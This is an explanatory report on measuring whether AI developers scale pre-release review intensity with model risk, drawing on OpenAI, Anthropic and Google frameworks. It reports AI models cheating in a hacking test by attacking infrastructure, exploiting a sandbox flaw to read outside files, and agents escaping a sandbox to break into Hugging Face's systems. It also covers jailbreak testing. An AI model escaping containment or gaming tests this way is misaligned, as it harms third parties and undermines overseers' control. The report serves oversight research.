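# Measuring whether AI developers review riskier model releases more intensively

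## How AI models are reviewed before release, and the question this raises

Before an AI company lets the public use a new model, its staff test what the model can do, try to get past its safeguards, write up the results and ask someone senior to approve the release. Developers of frontier models, the most capable of their day, do this partly to catch ordinary faults and partly to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computer systems. They say they look hardest where the damage could be greatest. Google DeepMind (2025), for example, wrote that its policy addresses risks in proportion to their severity and applies the most rigorous governance to critical threats.

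To check that claim, an outsider has to compare review intensity with risk level. Review intensity is how much examination a release receives before it goes out, in time, effort, approval requirements and recorded findings. Risk level is how much severe harm the release could cause, as rated by its developer or an independent measure. A release means one model in one configuration, so a model can count as two releases if a company offers it to everyone with strict safeguards and to vetted security researchers with looser ones.

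### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it must do when it finds them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares these frameworks across companies, and the recurring parts include a timetable for tests, some arrangement for accountability and conditions for halting development. The central part of a framework is its capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous capability at which the developer commits to stronger safeguards.

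OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the use of AI to improve AI. It defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A High model makes an existing route to such harm significantly easier, while a Critical model opens a route with no ready precedent. In biology, High means real help to a novice who wants to make a known threat, while Critical covers help to an expert who wants to create a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a High model, but a Critical model requires them during development.

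When OpenAI published this text, it had not yet decided what Critical safeguards would consist of, as the critical commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out. Until it decided, its rule was to halt further development. The case arose in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as the company's first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. Constantin (2026) had reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework, but OpenAI still judged Astra by the 2025 definitions.

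Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also has two tiers: Tracked Capability Levels for significant risks and Critical Capability Levels for severe ones. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons have both levels, but cyberattack has only a Critical level. At the Critical level, staff must add a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google also sets "alert thresholds", which flag a model that may reach a Critical level before its next full assessment.

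According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic previously tied rising capability levels to a single scale of AI Safety Levels and committed to pause if it could not put the required protections in place in time. It rewrote the policy in February 2026. The July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has four separate thresholds: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, AI systems with enough access and skill to commit serious sabotage, and the automation of research. Anthropic now separates what it will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not commit to taking the industry-wide measures alone.

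Companies use different names for similar levels of risk. OpenAI's High threshold in biology, Google's Critical level for the same field and the first of Anthropic's four thresholds all roughly describe a model that gives dangerous help to people with modest skills or resources. A "Critical" finding at Google may therefore correspond to a "High" one at OpenAI.

A threshold also does not always apply to a specific model. Anthropic's research threshold can be met if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that in November 2026 Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the filing, Anthropic wrote that this model had not met the threshold, though it called that assessment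 uncertain. The two statements can both be true, but they leave an outsider with two possible risk ratings for the same week.

### From checkpoint to public release

Training produces a series of saved versions of a model, called checkpoints. Developers first decide whether a new version needs the full review. OpenAI applies its framework to every frontier model it plans to release, and to updates with unexpectedly large gains. It ordinarily asks for no extra safety measures for a smaller model derived from one below its High capability threshold. Google first gives later versions of a model a lighter check, on things like size and general benchmark scores, and repeats the full assessment only if the gain could undermine its earlier reasoning. Developers do much of the work of matching review to risk at this stage, before anyone tests for the dangerous capability itself.

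OpenAI next puts every covered model through automated capability tests. For each test, it sets in advance a score that would indicate the model may have reached a threshold. To find the most an attacker could get out of the model, testers use its highest settings, the best available tools and a variant that almost never refuses. If the automated results leave doubt, the company's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of internal leaders, can ask for a "deep dive": experts probing the model by hand, laboratory studies, or an evaluation by outsiders.

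OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes both kinds of test. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Staff worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so they built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in both and chained them into working attacks, in one case escaping the browser to run commands on the host machine. OpenAI based the Critical rating on all of this evidence.

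Staff also attack the safeguards, because a dangerous capability matters less if nobody can access it. Much of this work is searching for jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff separately test whether the model would misbehave without a malicious user. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) divides these tests into fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits. In one test, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking exercises and planted an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of runs, and Astra in none.

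Outside organisations may also test the model. OpenAI will bring in outside testers if it judges that a release warrants deeper testing and if suitable testers are available. They often receive an unfinished checkpoint. According to OpenAI's entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, more than 100 outside testers worked for several months on checkpoints from various stages of training and safety work before GPT-4o's release in 2024.

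At OpenAI, the evidence then goes into two internal documents. A Capabilities Report gives the test results, and a Safeguards Report lists how harm could occur, how well each protection works and how much risk remains. The Safety Advisory Group can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient, but its advice is not binding. The chief executive or a delegate decides. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve the company's risk assessments, while Google leaves the decision to an "appropriate governance function" that it does not name.

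With the model, the developer usually publishes a system card, a document that reports its capabilities, safety tests and safeguards.

A company's own staff may have been using a model for some time before its public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats research, internal use and external release as separate stages, each with its own protections. For Astra, the company added an alignment evaluation that could block internal use. It has since argued, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. If more of the review work moves to these earlier stages, studying the last weeks before a launch will reveal less about the review as a whole.

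### What an outsider can see

Most of this process is not public. The public can see the framework, the system card, whatever the company writes at launch, and sometimes an outside tester's report. It normally cannot see the Capabilities Report, the Safeguards Report, the committee's advice, a record of who disagreed, or a count of the hours spent.

OpenAI also commits to publishing the scope of its tests, the results in each area and the reasoning behind a major release, with redactions where it considers them necessary. For a model beyond the High threshold, it adds information on safeguards. The public document should therefore be longer for a model that crosses this threshold, even if staff reviewed it no more intensively than the previous one.

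Anthropic publishes a system card when it releases a model, and a Risk Report on all its publicly available models every three to six months. At least 200 employees see the full Risk Report, and the public sees a redacted version. Anthropic must get an outside review of a report that covers a model past the research threshold and has significant redactions. It must also get one if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the policy alongside the company's board, asks for it, though a review requested by the Trust may stay private. In the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the chapter on misaligned models runs to more than sixty pages, and about one of them describes how a model is reviewed before internal use.

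Companies occasionally disclose part of a review's timeline. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, posted on 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It confirmed the rating on 1 September and released the model on 3 September. Outsiders know these dates because OpenAI chose to publish them. Companies have less reason to publish such dates for models that raise no alarm, but a comparison needs those releases just as much.

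### Rise, stay flat or fall

The question, then, is whether review intensity rises, stays flat or falls as the risk level of releases rises.

If developers review riskier models more intensively, they are changing their reviews in the direction they said they would, but not necessarily by enough. A company could double its testing between two models and still test the second one too little if it is far more dangerous or far better at hiding what it can do.

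A flat result is harder to interpret. The developer may already examine every model as thoroughly as it can, including the less dangerous ones. Or review may have become a fixed routine that fits the launch schedule, so that a higher risk rating changes a model's safeguards and label but not how thoroughly anyone examines it. The second explanation would be hard to reconcile with Google DeepMind's language about proportionality. It would conflict less with OpenAI's text, because OpenAI promises safeguards and reports at its thresholds but leaves extra testing largely to the judgement of its advisory group.

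If review intensity falls as models become more dangerous, a developer will have judged a very dangerous model safe to release after examining it less than its milder predecessors. The developer would then owe an explanation of why less review was enough. But it could shorten its review a great deal and still comply with the three frameworks, because none of them sets a minimum number of days or staff hours for testing before release.

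### Pressure or efficiency

People who believe that review has become less thorough blame competition. They argue that a company's most capable model is also its most valuable, and the one it most fears a rival will match, so the pressure to release is greatest when the risk is greatest. Their best-known evidence is a 2025 newspaper report that OpenAI had cut testing from months to days.

The companies concede parts of this. Anthropic writes that safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities", and that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without them, provided it says so publicly and stays more protective than the rival. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further, writing that no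 lab can responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and that the voluntary frameworks should become mandatory and be enforced by outside auditors, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026).

There is also some evidence that more time improves testing. In a 2024 review of its own compliance, still posted on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admitted finishing a round of tests three days late. It wrote that the delay had let its teams get more out of the model and so produce better evaluations, and it lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work. Anthropic had a motive to say this because it was explaining a missed deadline, but the statement still amounts to an admission that the shorter schedule would have given worse results.

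Some people think review has become more efficient because developers repeat much of the same work with each release. OpenAI argued in 2025 that more frequent releases call for automated tests that scale, with periodic deeper studies to check that the automated tests still work. It added that many safeguards carry over from one release to the next, so most releases may need little new stress-testing. On this view, hours per release fall because reviewers learn from experience.

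Automation strengthens the argument. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of developing an internal method to find at least as many jailbreaks of its chemical and biological safeguards as the hundreds of participants in its bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders for such finds, had found combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company built an automated system, compared it with bounties that ran from April to September, and declared the goal met in October, almost three months early. If software can do the work of hundreds of people, calendar days are a poor measure of effort. But Anthropic assessed its own result, and the comparison covered known safeguards against known kinds of misuse. Such savings in effort are most believable for a release that resembles the last one, because tests and safeguards carried over from earlier models are least likely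 to fit a model that crosses a new threshold.

Developers have not always rushed recent releases, either. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could catch up, according to Eadicicco (2026), *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. However, the companies announced these delays themselves, and they would be unlikely to announce a hurried review.

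Both camps can accept that a riskier model sometimes got a shorter review, but they disagree about whether the developer still found the serious problems. If reviews got shorter because they became more efficient, the developer should find at least as many serious problems as before, and outsiders should find few that it missed. If they got shorter because the developer was under pressure, users and attackers should find the missed problems after release.

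## Defining review intensity and risk level

Anyone trying to show that a riskier model got a shorter review first has to define "riskier" and "shorter", and both are hard to define. Staff can test a model for fewer days but with more people and better tools. A company can also rate a model as low risk while calling it riskier than any of its predecessors, as Anthropic did in its June 2026 assessment of the danger of new biological and chemical weapons.

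### Four components of review intensity

Review intensity has four components: time and effort, outside access, approval, and record.

Time and effort covers the calendar days, staff hours, and computing power that the developer's own people put into a review, along with the number and difficulty of the tests. Calendar days are the easiest of these to find out, but the amount of work done in a day can vary widely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a trial in which five three-person teams used the model to build scenarios for a biological catastrophe. In another, seven chemists with PhDs worked with the model while three had only the internet. An automated virology quiz might take just as long without anyone present.

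Outside access is what outside testers get to do. The access window sets an upper limit on testing time, but testers may work for only part of it, on an unfinished checkpoint, or without the information they need. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's argument on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but redacted nothing. A yes-or-no measure of outside review would not distinguish this review from one in which a team spent a month with the model.

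Approval covers how many people or bodies must sign off on a release, how senior they are, and whether they can block the launch. These are ordered categories rather than quantities, and they may not vary with risk. For example, when Anthropic updates its risk assessment for a new model, it generally follows the same internal process as for a full Risk Report, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination. Such a company could require demanding sign-off for every model without requiring more for riskier ones.

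The record is what the reviewers write down. Documentation depth measures it by how many risk-relevant subjects a document covers and how much checkable detail it gives on each.

The four measures can move in opposite directions. Anthropic writes that once it has the protections a capability threshold calls for, it may go into less detail on whether a model has crossed that threshold, because the answer matters less to its overall assessment. The record on that question can therefore become less detailed as models become more dangerous, even while staff spend more time attacking the safeguards. Automation can reduce staff hours while increasing the number of tests. A discovery about a real route to a weapon may lengthen the review but reduce how much the company can safely publish.

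Adding the components into one score is risky because the choice of weights can decide which release appears to have had the stronger review. Suppose one release got twice the staff hours of another but half the outside working time. If both components count equally on a proportional scale, the two releases tie. Weighting outside time slightly more makes the first release's review weaker than the second's, while weighting it slightly less makes it stronger. The weights therefore need a justification. Staff hours and contractor hours can reasonably be added because they share a unit. Evidence on how many serious flaws each kind of work catches could justify weights for the rest. Without that evidence, reporting four separate results is more honest than reporting one total, and the total is unnecessary if all four rise together.

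### Three ways to rate risk

Companies use "risk" both for what a model could do without safeguards and for the danger that remains once safeguards are in place. Anthropic, for example, treated Mythos 5 as able to help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons, but judged the catastrophic risk from such weapons low because of its safeguards. The low rating already reflects the safety work that an outsider wants to measure, so a comparison should start from capability without safeguards and then account separately for who gets access.

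The developer's own risk tier is the obvious measure of that capability. It specifically concerns severe harm, and the staff who assign it can test a version of the model that almost never refuses requests, which few outsiders can do. The tier also triggers the company's duties under its own safety framework, so it is fair to judge the company by it.

But tiers are coarse. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch after that. It didn't apply the next label, Critical, to any model until Astra in September, so capability grew a good deal within a single tier.

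The definitions also change. On 26 May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, saying the new version would track the threat better. Two weeks later it judged that Mythos 5 did not meet the new threshold, but added that the model might already replace world-class experts in a few areas. Even if the revision was an improvement, comparing tiers across that date means comparing two definitions. A company can also use two definitions at once. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, while its Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths.

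A risk tier is also a judgement, and outsiders may disagree with it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February 2026 case that the risk from automated research was very low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a newsletter commentary on the system card, calls such ratings ultimately a matter of "vibes". He thinks the decisions are usually good, but he rejects Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 had not met the research threshold. He points to a METR estimate that AI was speeding up research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3. The threshold was a doubling, so the tier depended on a difference smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate.

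An independent capability score avoids some of this. It puts every developer's models on one scale, it is finer than a tier, and outsiders can calculate it without the company's permission. Anthropic also tracks its models with a general index, the Anthropic ECI, but calculates it internally. However, general ability is only a proxy for dangerous ability, and small differences in a score can mean nothing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives an example from a virology test that includes images. On the old version of the test, Claude Opus 5 beat Mythos 5 by 0.59 to 0.56. After Anthropic adapted the test to newer models, Mythos 5 beat Opus 5 by 0.59 to 0.55. Anthropic rightly does not consider the changes meaningful, but a ranking based on either version alone would not have shown that the order was uncertain.

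Outsiders also tend to test the public release with its safeguards on. Fable 5 performs about as well on cyber tasks as the older Claude Opus 4.8, because filters detect those requests and pass them to Opus 4.8. An outside test of Fable 5's hacking ability would therefore mostly measure Opus 4.8.

Reach of deployment means how many people can use a release, who they are and what they can do with it. It is visible on launch day, and it can raise the danger even when the model stays the same. When Anthropic made the model behind Mythos 5 generally available as Fable 5, its assessment had to cover two more ways a misaligned model could cause harm, by undermining research at other AI developers and by undermining decisions in major governments.

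Reach is a poor measure of risk on its own, because a harmless model with a hundred million users would rank above a dangerous one with a hundred. Developers also choose a model's reach after seeing its test results. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports that the company at first limited this class of model to a handful of organisations because it considered no existing safeguards sufficient, then released a public version less than three months later. An outsider who took the initial narrow access as a sign of low risk would have been wrong, since the company restricted access because it thought the model was dangerous.

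A comparison should therefore include capability and reach as separate measures. It should also include the risk tier the developer assigns, although that tier has a more serious problem than being too coarse.

### Why the developer's tier is circular

The tier is an output of the review. This can make scrutiny appear to follow risk when it does not, and the mechanism is easiest to see in steps:

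1. The developer runs automated tests on a new model.
2. For some models, staff go further and bring in experts, laboratory studies or outside testers.
3. The extra work uncovers dangerous abilities that the automated tests missed.
4. The developer raises the tier of those models.
5. An outsider lines up tiers with hours of review and finds that the high-tier models got more hours.

A developer can appear to review riskier models more intensively even if it assigns reviews at random, because deeper reviews detect more danger. Suppose ten models are equally dangerous, and all dangerous enough to count as High. Five get a deep review, which detects this four times out of five, and five get a light review, which detects it one time in five. On average, the developer will rate five models High, four of which had a deep review, and five below High, one of which had a deep review. An outsider relying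 on these ratings would see deep reviews for 80% of the models rated High and 20% of the rest, and would wrongly conclude that the developer reviews dangerous models more intensively.

If staff go further in step 2 because the automated tests looked alarming, however, they are doing the proportional review that companies promise. The deep dives that OpenAI's advisory group can order work this way. Astra's review seems to have done so too, because the company voiced its concern before it ran the further evaluations that confirmed the Critical rating. But a table with one row per model, showing the final tier and the total hours, would look the same if the further evaluations had come first and led to the concern.

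The bias can also run the other way. OpenAI says that it has treated models as crossing a threshold, without direct evidence that they had, when it could not rule this out. Under that rule, a thorough review can lower a model's tier. Suppose all ten models were actually below High, and the developer called each one High unless a review cleared it. The deep reviews would clear four out of five models and the light reviews only one out of five, so four of the five models still labelled "High" would have had light reviews. An outsider therefore needs to know whether a developer assigns the higher or lower tier when it is unsure, and a company may make that choice differently in biology than in cybersecurity.

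### Rating risk before the review begins

The remedy is to rate each model using only what people knew before the review began. An outsider can use the tier and capability score of the developer's previous model, the usual gain from one generation to the next, and the access the developer has announced. Developers have better information, such as training plans and early checkpoints, and they already make such forecasts. Under OpenAI's framework, staff should start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before the formal finding. Anthropic's November finding on the research threshold, which Zinner reported, was also a forecast.

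A risk rating set before the review begins cannot be influenced by what the review finds, which removes the circularity at step 4. However, it will miss surprises, which may be the cases that matter most. For example, OpenAI's earlier releases would have suggested a rating of High for Astra, not Critical. It is also hard to say when a review begins, because developers test checkpoints throughout training.

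A noisy rating also makes the relationship look weaker than it is. If the errors in the rating are random, the slope an outsider estimates will on average equal the true slope multiplied by V/(V + N), where V is the variance of true risk across models and N is the variance of the errors. If V and N are equal, the estimated slope will average half the true slope. An outsider could then report no relationship for a company that does review riskier models more intensively. It makes sense to run the comparison twice, once with the advance rating and once with the final tier. If review intensity rises with the final tier but not with the advance rating, circularity is a likely reason, though an inaccurate advance rating could produce the same result.

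### The comparison as a model

With these definitions, the comparison fits on one line:

ln(I) = a(developer) + b·risk + c·novelty + g·date + error

*I* is one component of review intensity for one release, such as staff hours. Taking its natural logarithm, ln, makes equal proportional changes count equally, so going from 100 to 200 hours counts the same as going from 1,000 to 2,000. The logarithm works best for measures of time and effort. It is undefined at zero, the value for a release with no outside testing, so whether testers got any access has to be analyzed separately before comparing how much they got. Sign-off requires a model for ordered categories.

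The term *a(developer)* gives each company its own starting level of review intensity. This is needed because one company may log every hour of review while another logs only the formal tests, and some may have more staff. Each release is therefore compared with others from the same developer, so a large company does not look more careful just because of its size.

*Risk* is the risk level, preferably the advance rating. The scaling slope, *b*, is the change in ln(I) associated with a one-step increase in risk, other things held equal. A slope of 0.69 means review doubles with each step, because e to the power 0.69 is about 2. A slope of zero means no relationship, and a negative slope means riskier models get less review. If the steps are tiers, the equation treats the step from below High to High as equal to the step from High to Critical, which nobody has established.

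*Novelty* is the distance from the last model the developer reviewed, and *c* is the extra work that goes with it. The gain in a capability score, together with a count of new features, tools or safeguards, is a reasonable measure of novelty. Leaving novelty out would distort the slope, because a developer's riskiest model is often also its newest kind of model. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model did not advance the company's capability frontier. The company could therefore rely on limits it had already established for a more capable predecessor. Mythos 5 did advance the frontier, so staff evaluated the research threshold afresh. Novelty would explain that extra work even if nobody had considered risk.

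*Date* is the release date, and *g* captures whatever changes for all releases over time, such as better automation or tighter schedules. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *b* is 0.4 and *g* is −0.5 per year. On any given date, a model one step riskier gets about 49% more hours than an equally novel one. But if the company's next model is one step riskier and arrives a year later, the two effects add up to −0.1, and it gets about 10% fewer hours than its predecessor. A critic who says that review shrank as risk rose and a company that says it examines its riskier models harder would then both be right. Estimating *b* and *g* separates these two effects, but a negative *g* could mean either that staff became more efficient or that they cut corners under pressure.

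*Error* covers all other influences, such as a holiday or a tester dropping out. Later releases tend to be riskier, so b and g are hard to estimate separately when there are few releases.

### A smooth rise or a jump

Using a single slope b assumes that scrutiny rises steadily with risk, but safety frameworks mostly describe jumps. OpenAI, for example, says that it may seek outside stress tests of safeguards, particularly for models past its High threshold. To allow for a jump, an outsider can add a term d·T, where d is the size of the jump and T is 1 for models past the threshold and 0 for the others.

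A risk score that varies within tiers is needed to tell whether review rises smoothly with risk or jumps at a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 20 points and three models score 10, 19 and 21. If review rises smoothly, the models at 19 and 21 get almost the same review, but if it jumps, the model at 19 gets the same review as the one at 10. Tiers alone can't distinguish these patterns because they give the models at 10 and 19 the same label. The difference matters for safety because a model at 19 may be nearly as dangerous as one at 21, and a test error could put it on the wrong side of the threshold.

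A third possibility is that review intensity peaks near a risk threshold and then falls. OpenAI's governance framework mentions stress tests for models "approaching or reaching" a new tier. Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 fit the same pattern. For known weapons, where Anthropic already assumed the model was dangerous, it reused three existing automated tests alongside expert probing. It focused the trial with five teams on novel weapons, where it found the judgement much less clear than for previous models. Review effort of this kind follows uncertainty more than danger. That is a sensible use of reviewers' time, but a straight line fitted to the data could have a slope near zero.

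### One model, two releases

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They have the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and so the same underlying abilities. Fable 5 went to the general public with filters on biology, cybersecurity and some other subjects. The launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reports that under 5% of sessions trigger the filters on average. Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers with some of those safeguards lifted.

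The two configurations count as two releases, but they did not get separate reviews. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 for underlying capability and Fable 5 for what the public would experience. Anthropic has not published the hours involved, but suppose staff spent 1,000 hours on shared capability tests, 300 attacking Fable 5's filters and 50 checking who should get Mythos 5. Counting the shared work twice would produce two intensive reviews, of 1,300 and 1,050 hours, when staff worked only 1,350 hours in total. The double counting would recur with versions 5.1 and 5.2, which Anthropic launched in the same paired form. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) dates the latest pair to 9 November, which makes six releases from three models in five months.

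It is better to count the shared work once, for the model, and the remaining work separately for each release. Even then, the pair is weak evidence about the scaling slope, because there is no agreement on which release is riskier. Their capability without safeguards is identical, but Fable 5 has greater reach, while a malicious user could do more with Mythos 5. And if Fable 5 took more hours to review, that may just be because it had more filters to test.

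### A small update to a dangerous model

Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September, had a high risk level and, in biology, low novelty. Biology experts who had probed both versions rated it as no more helpful than Mythos 5, and Anthropic kept the same biological safeguards for the public version. Anthropic also states that, for models that do not advance the frontier, it may skip laborious work such as uplift trials, which measure how much a model improves people's performance. Mythos 5.1 still got expert probing and a 16-hour exercise with five biologists, but the card's account of human tests includes no results from a trial like the earlier five-team one. In the model of review intensity, high risk raises the expected intensity and low novelty lowers it, so a lighter review of Mythos 5.1 would not by itself show that Anthropic ignores risk.

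Novelty needs a separate value for each kind of risk. Mythos 5.1 had low novelty in biology, but Anthropic found it somewhat better than earlier models at acting covertly. During external testing, it also exploited a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, to read files outside it.

Novelty should also be measured from the last model that got a full review. If a developer issues five updates that each gain two points on some index, each looks minor next to the one before, but the last is ten points above the fully reviewed model. Comparing each update only with the previous one could therefore let a large cumulative change avoid full review. OpenAI's governance framework leaves some room for this. It allows lighter evaluations when an updated model comes out, and it does not consider a new model report necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed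 since the last report.

### A model used only inside the company

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic's staff used heavily for coding and other work, and that the company did not intend to release. Model 2 has no launch date, so the days of review before launch can't be counted. Because its public reach is zero, a risk measure based on reach alone would rank it among Anthropic's safest models, even though a model used inside an AI company may have access to valuable code and to the systems that train its successors. Anthropic's August Risk Report claims that, for some kinds of misalignment, catastrophic harm from outside use is unlikely compared with harm from internal use.

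The definition of a release can cover internal use if it includes availability to employees. The review then ends on the day staff in general can use the model, and reach has to include what the model can access as well as how many people use it. Internal releases should be grouped separately because different rules apply to them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers internal agents if they substantially advance the capability frontier, while OpenAI's governance framework covers internal use only in some cases, for the risk that a model gets around oversight. If a model is later released publicly, the review work done before internal use should also count towards the public release.

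## Internal review time and testing effort

When a developer doesn't publish staff hours, an outsider has to estimate the length of a review from dates. Four dates matter most: when the first testable checkpoint existed, when staff in general began using the model, when the company announced that the model had reached or might reach a capability threshold, and when it released the model. The time between the first testable checkpoint and the release is an upper limit on how long anyone could have tested the model before release. The time between a threshold announcement and the release is easier to find, but it leaves out the testing that led to the announcement.

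The first two dates are usually missing, though other details can narrow them down. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) dates the newer software flaws in its follow-up to ExploitBench to between June and August 2026, so staff were still preparing capability tests as late as August. It also mentions two alignment tests that staff wrote after Astra had finished training. Some of the review therefore happened late, on a finished or nearly finished model, but these details don't show when the review began.

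### Calendar days and effort

People can do a lot of work in a few calendar days. To prepare for models that might reach its Critical threshold in biology, OpenAI held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity experts, which amounts to up to 50 person-days of work.

Automated testing has the opposite effect. In OpenAI's browser test, Astra took 29 hours to break into a build that turned out to lack some security features, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. Astra could run up to 64 subagents (helper copies working in parallel). OpenAI's experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but the rules barred them from offering ideas. Those 41 hours used a lot of computing and an unknown, possibly small, amount of staff time.

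Long tests are also less useful if nobody is monitoring them. In July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal hacking tests escaped their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The model mainly responsible was one that OpenAI used only for research, but GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. In its incident report, OpenAI dates the agents' first message on an improvised message board to 12 May. Staff identified unusual activity on the board's server on 5 July, after the server had failed, but did not begin stopping the test runs until 19 July, eight days after the agents had got into Hugging Face. OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. A count of testing days would include all eight weeks before anyone noticed the activity.

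An outsider has to separate examination, which is testing the model or its safeguards, from repair, which is changing the model, the safeguards or the computer systems around them. Retesting a repaired system adds to review intensity, but the repair itself does not, even though it may improve safety more than another round of tests would.

### The 2025 report of testing in days

The newspaper report critics cite most appeared in the Financial Times in April 2025. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a news agency summary, eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that OpenAI's staff and outside groups had recently been given just days to evaluate its models. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One current tester said this was the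 time to be more cautious.

The sources also complained about how OpenAI tested its models. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* explains that OpenAI had promised to test for misuse with specially trained versions of its models, such as versions given extra training in biology. This requires custom data and outside experts, and the newspaper reported that OpenAI had done it only for older, less capable models. A former technical employee also criticised testing checkpoints instead of the final model.

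OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the models it released. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that no standard required specially trained versions, and that it followed best practice and documented its methods openly. In The Decoder's account, OpenAI defended the shorter schedule and did not deny it.

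The article is good evidence that some testers had very little time, but weaker evidence about total effort. "Six months" may describe the whole period before GPT-4's launch, while "days" may describe what one group of testers got. If both figures measure the same thing, and "days" means about six, the time fell by a factor of thirty. OpenAI's reply would then imply that staff did thirty times as much useful testing per day. That is plausible for automated question sets, which computers can run in parallel, but hard to believe for experts probing a model by hand.

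The comparison also can't separate the effect of risk from the effect of release date. o3 was more capable than GPT-4, but it arrived two years later, when OpenAI had more tools and more competitors. GPT-4 also has no risk tier to compare, because OpenAI didn't publish its Preparedness Framework until December 2023.

The "days" of 2025 do not describe the whole review of two more recent models, GPT-5.6 and Astra, though the published intervals for both are far shorter than six months. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July 2026, reports that private firms began attack testing on 3 June, 36 days earlier, and describes the company's safeguard testing as more intensive than for any previous release. Astra was released 27 days after OpenAI publicly warned about the model's hacking ability. It followed GPT-5.6 by 56 days, and at that pace a six-month review would have to start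 long before the previous model launched.

OpenAI has also dealt with part of the complaint about specially trained versions. It gave several new biology tests to a version of Astra that rarely refuses requests. The tests used unpublished laboratory results so that the model could not have seen the answers. They do not show how much more dangerous the model would become with extra training in biology, and finding that out was the point of the original promise.

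### Reconstructing Astra's review

Astra is the best-documented case because OpenAI published several posts about it before launch. The posts mix the review of Astra with the response to the Hugging Face incident, which did not involve Astra. The table separates the two.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| 19–20 July | Stopped the hacking tests behind the Hugging Face incident | Repair |
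| Two weeks after the incident, exact dates unpublished | Paused some training of its latest models, including Astra | Repair |
| The days before 7 August | Tested Astra's coding and hacking abilities | Review |
| 7 August | Warned that it could not rule out Critical capability | Result of review |
| 7 August to 1 September | Ran more capability and safeguard tests while tightening security | Review and repair |
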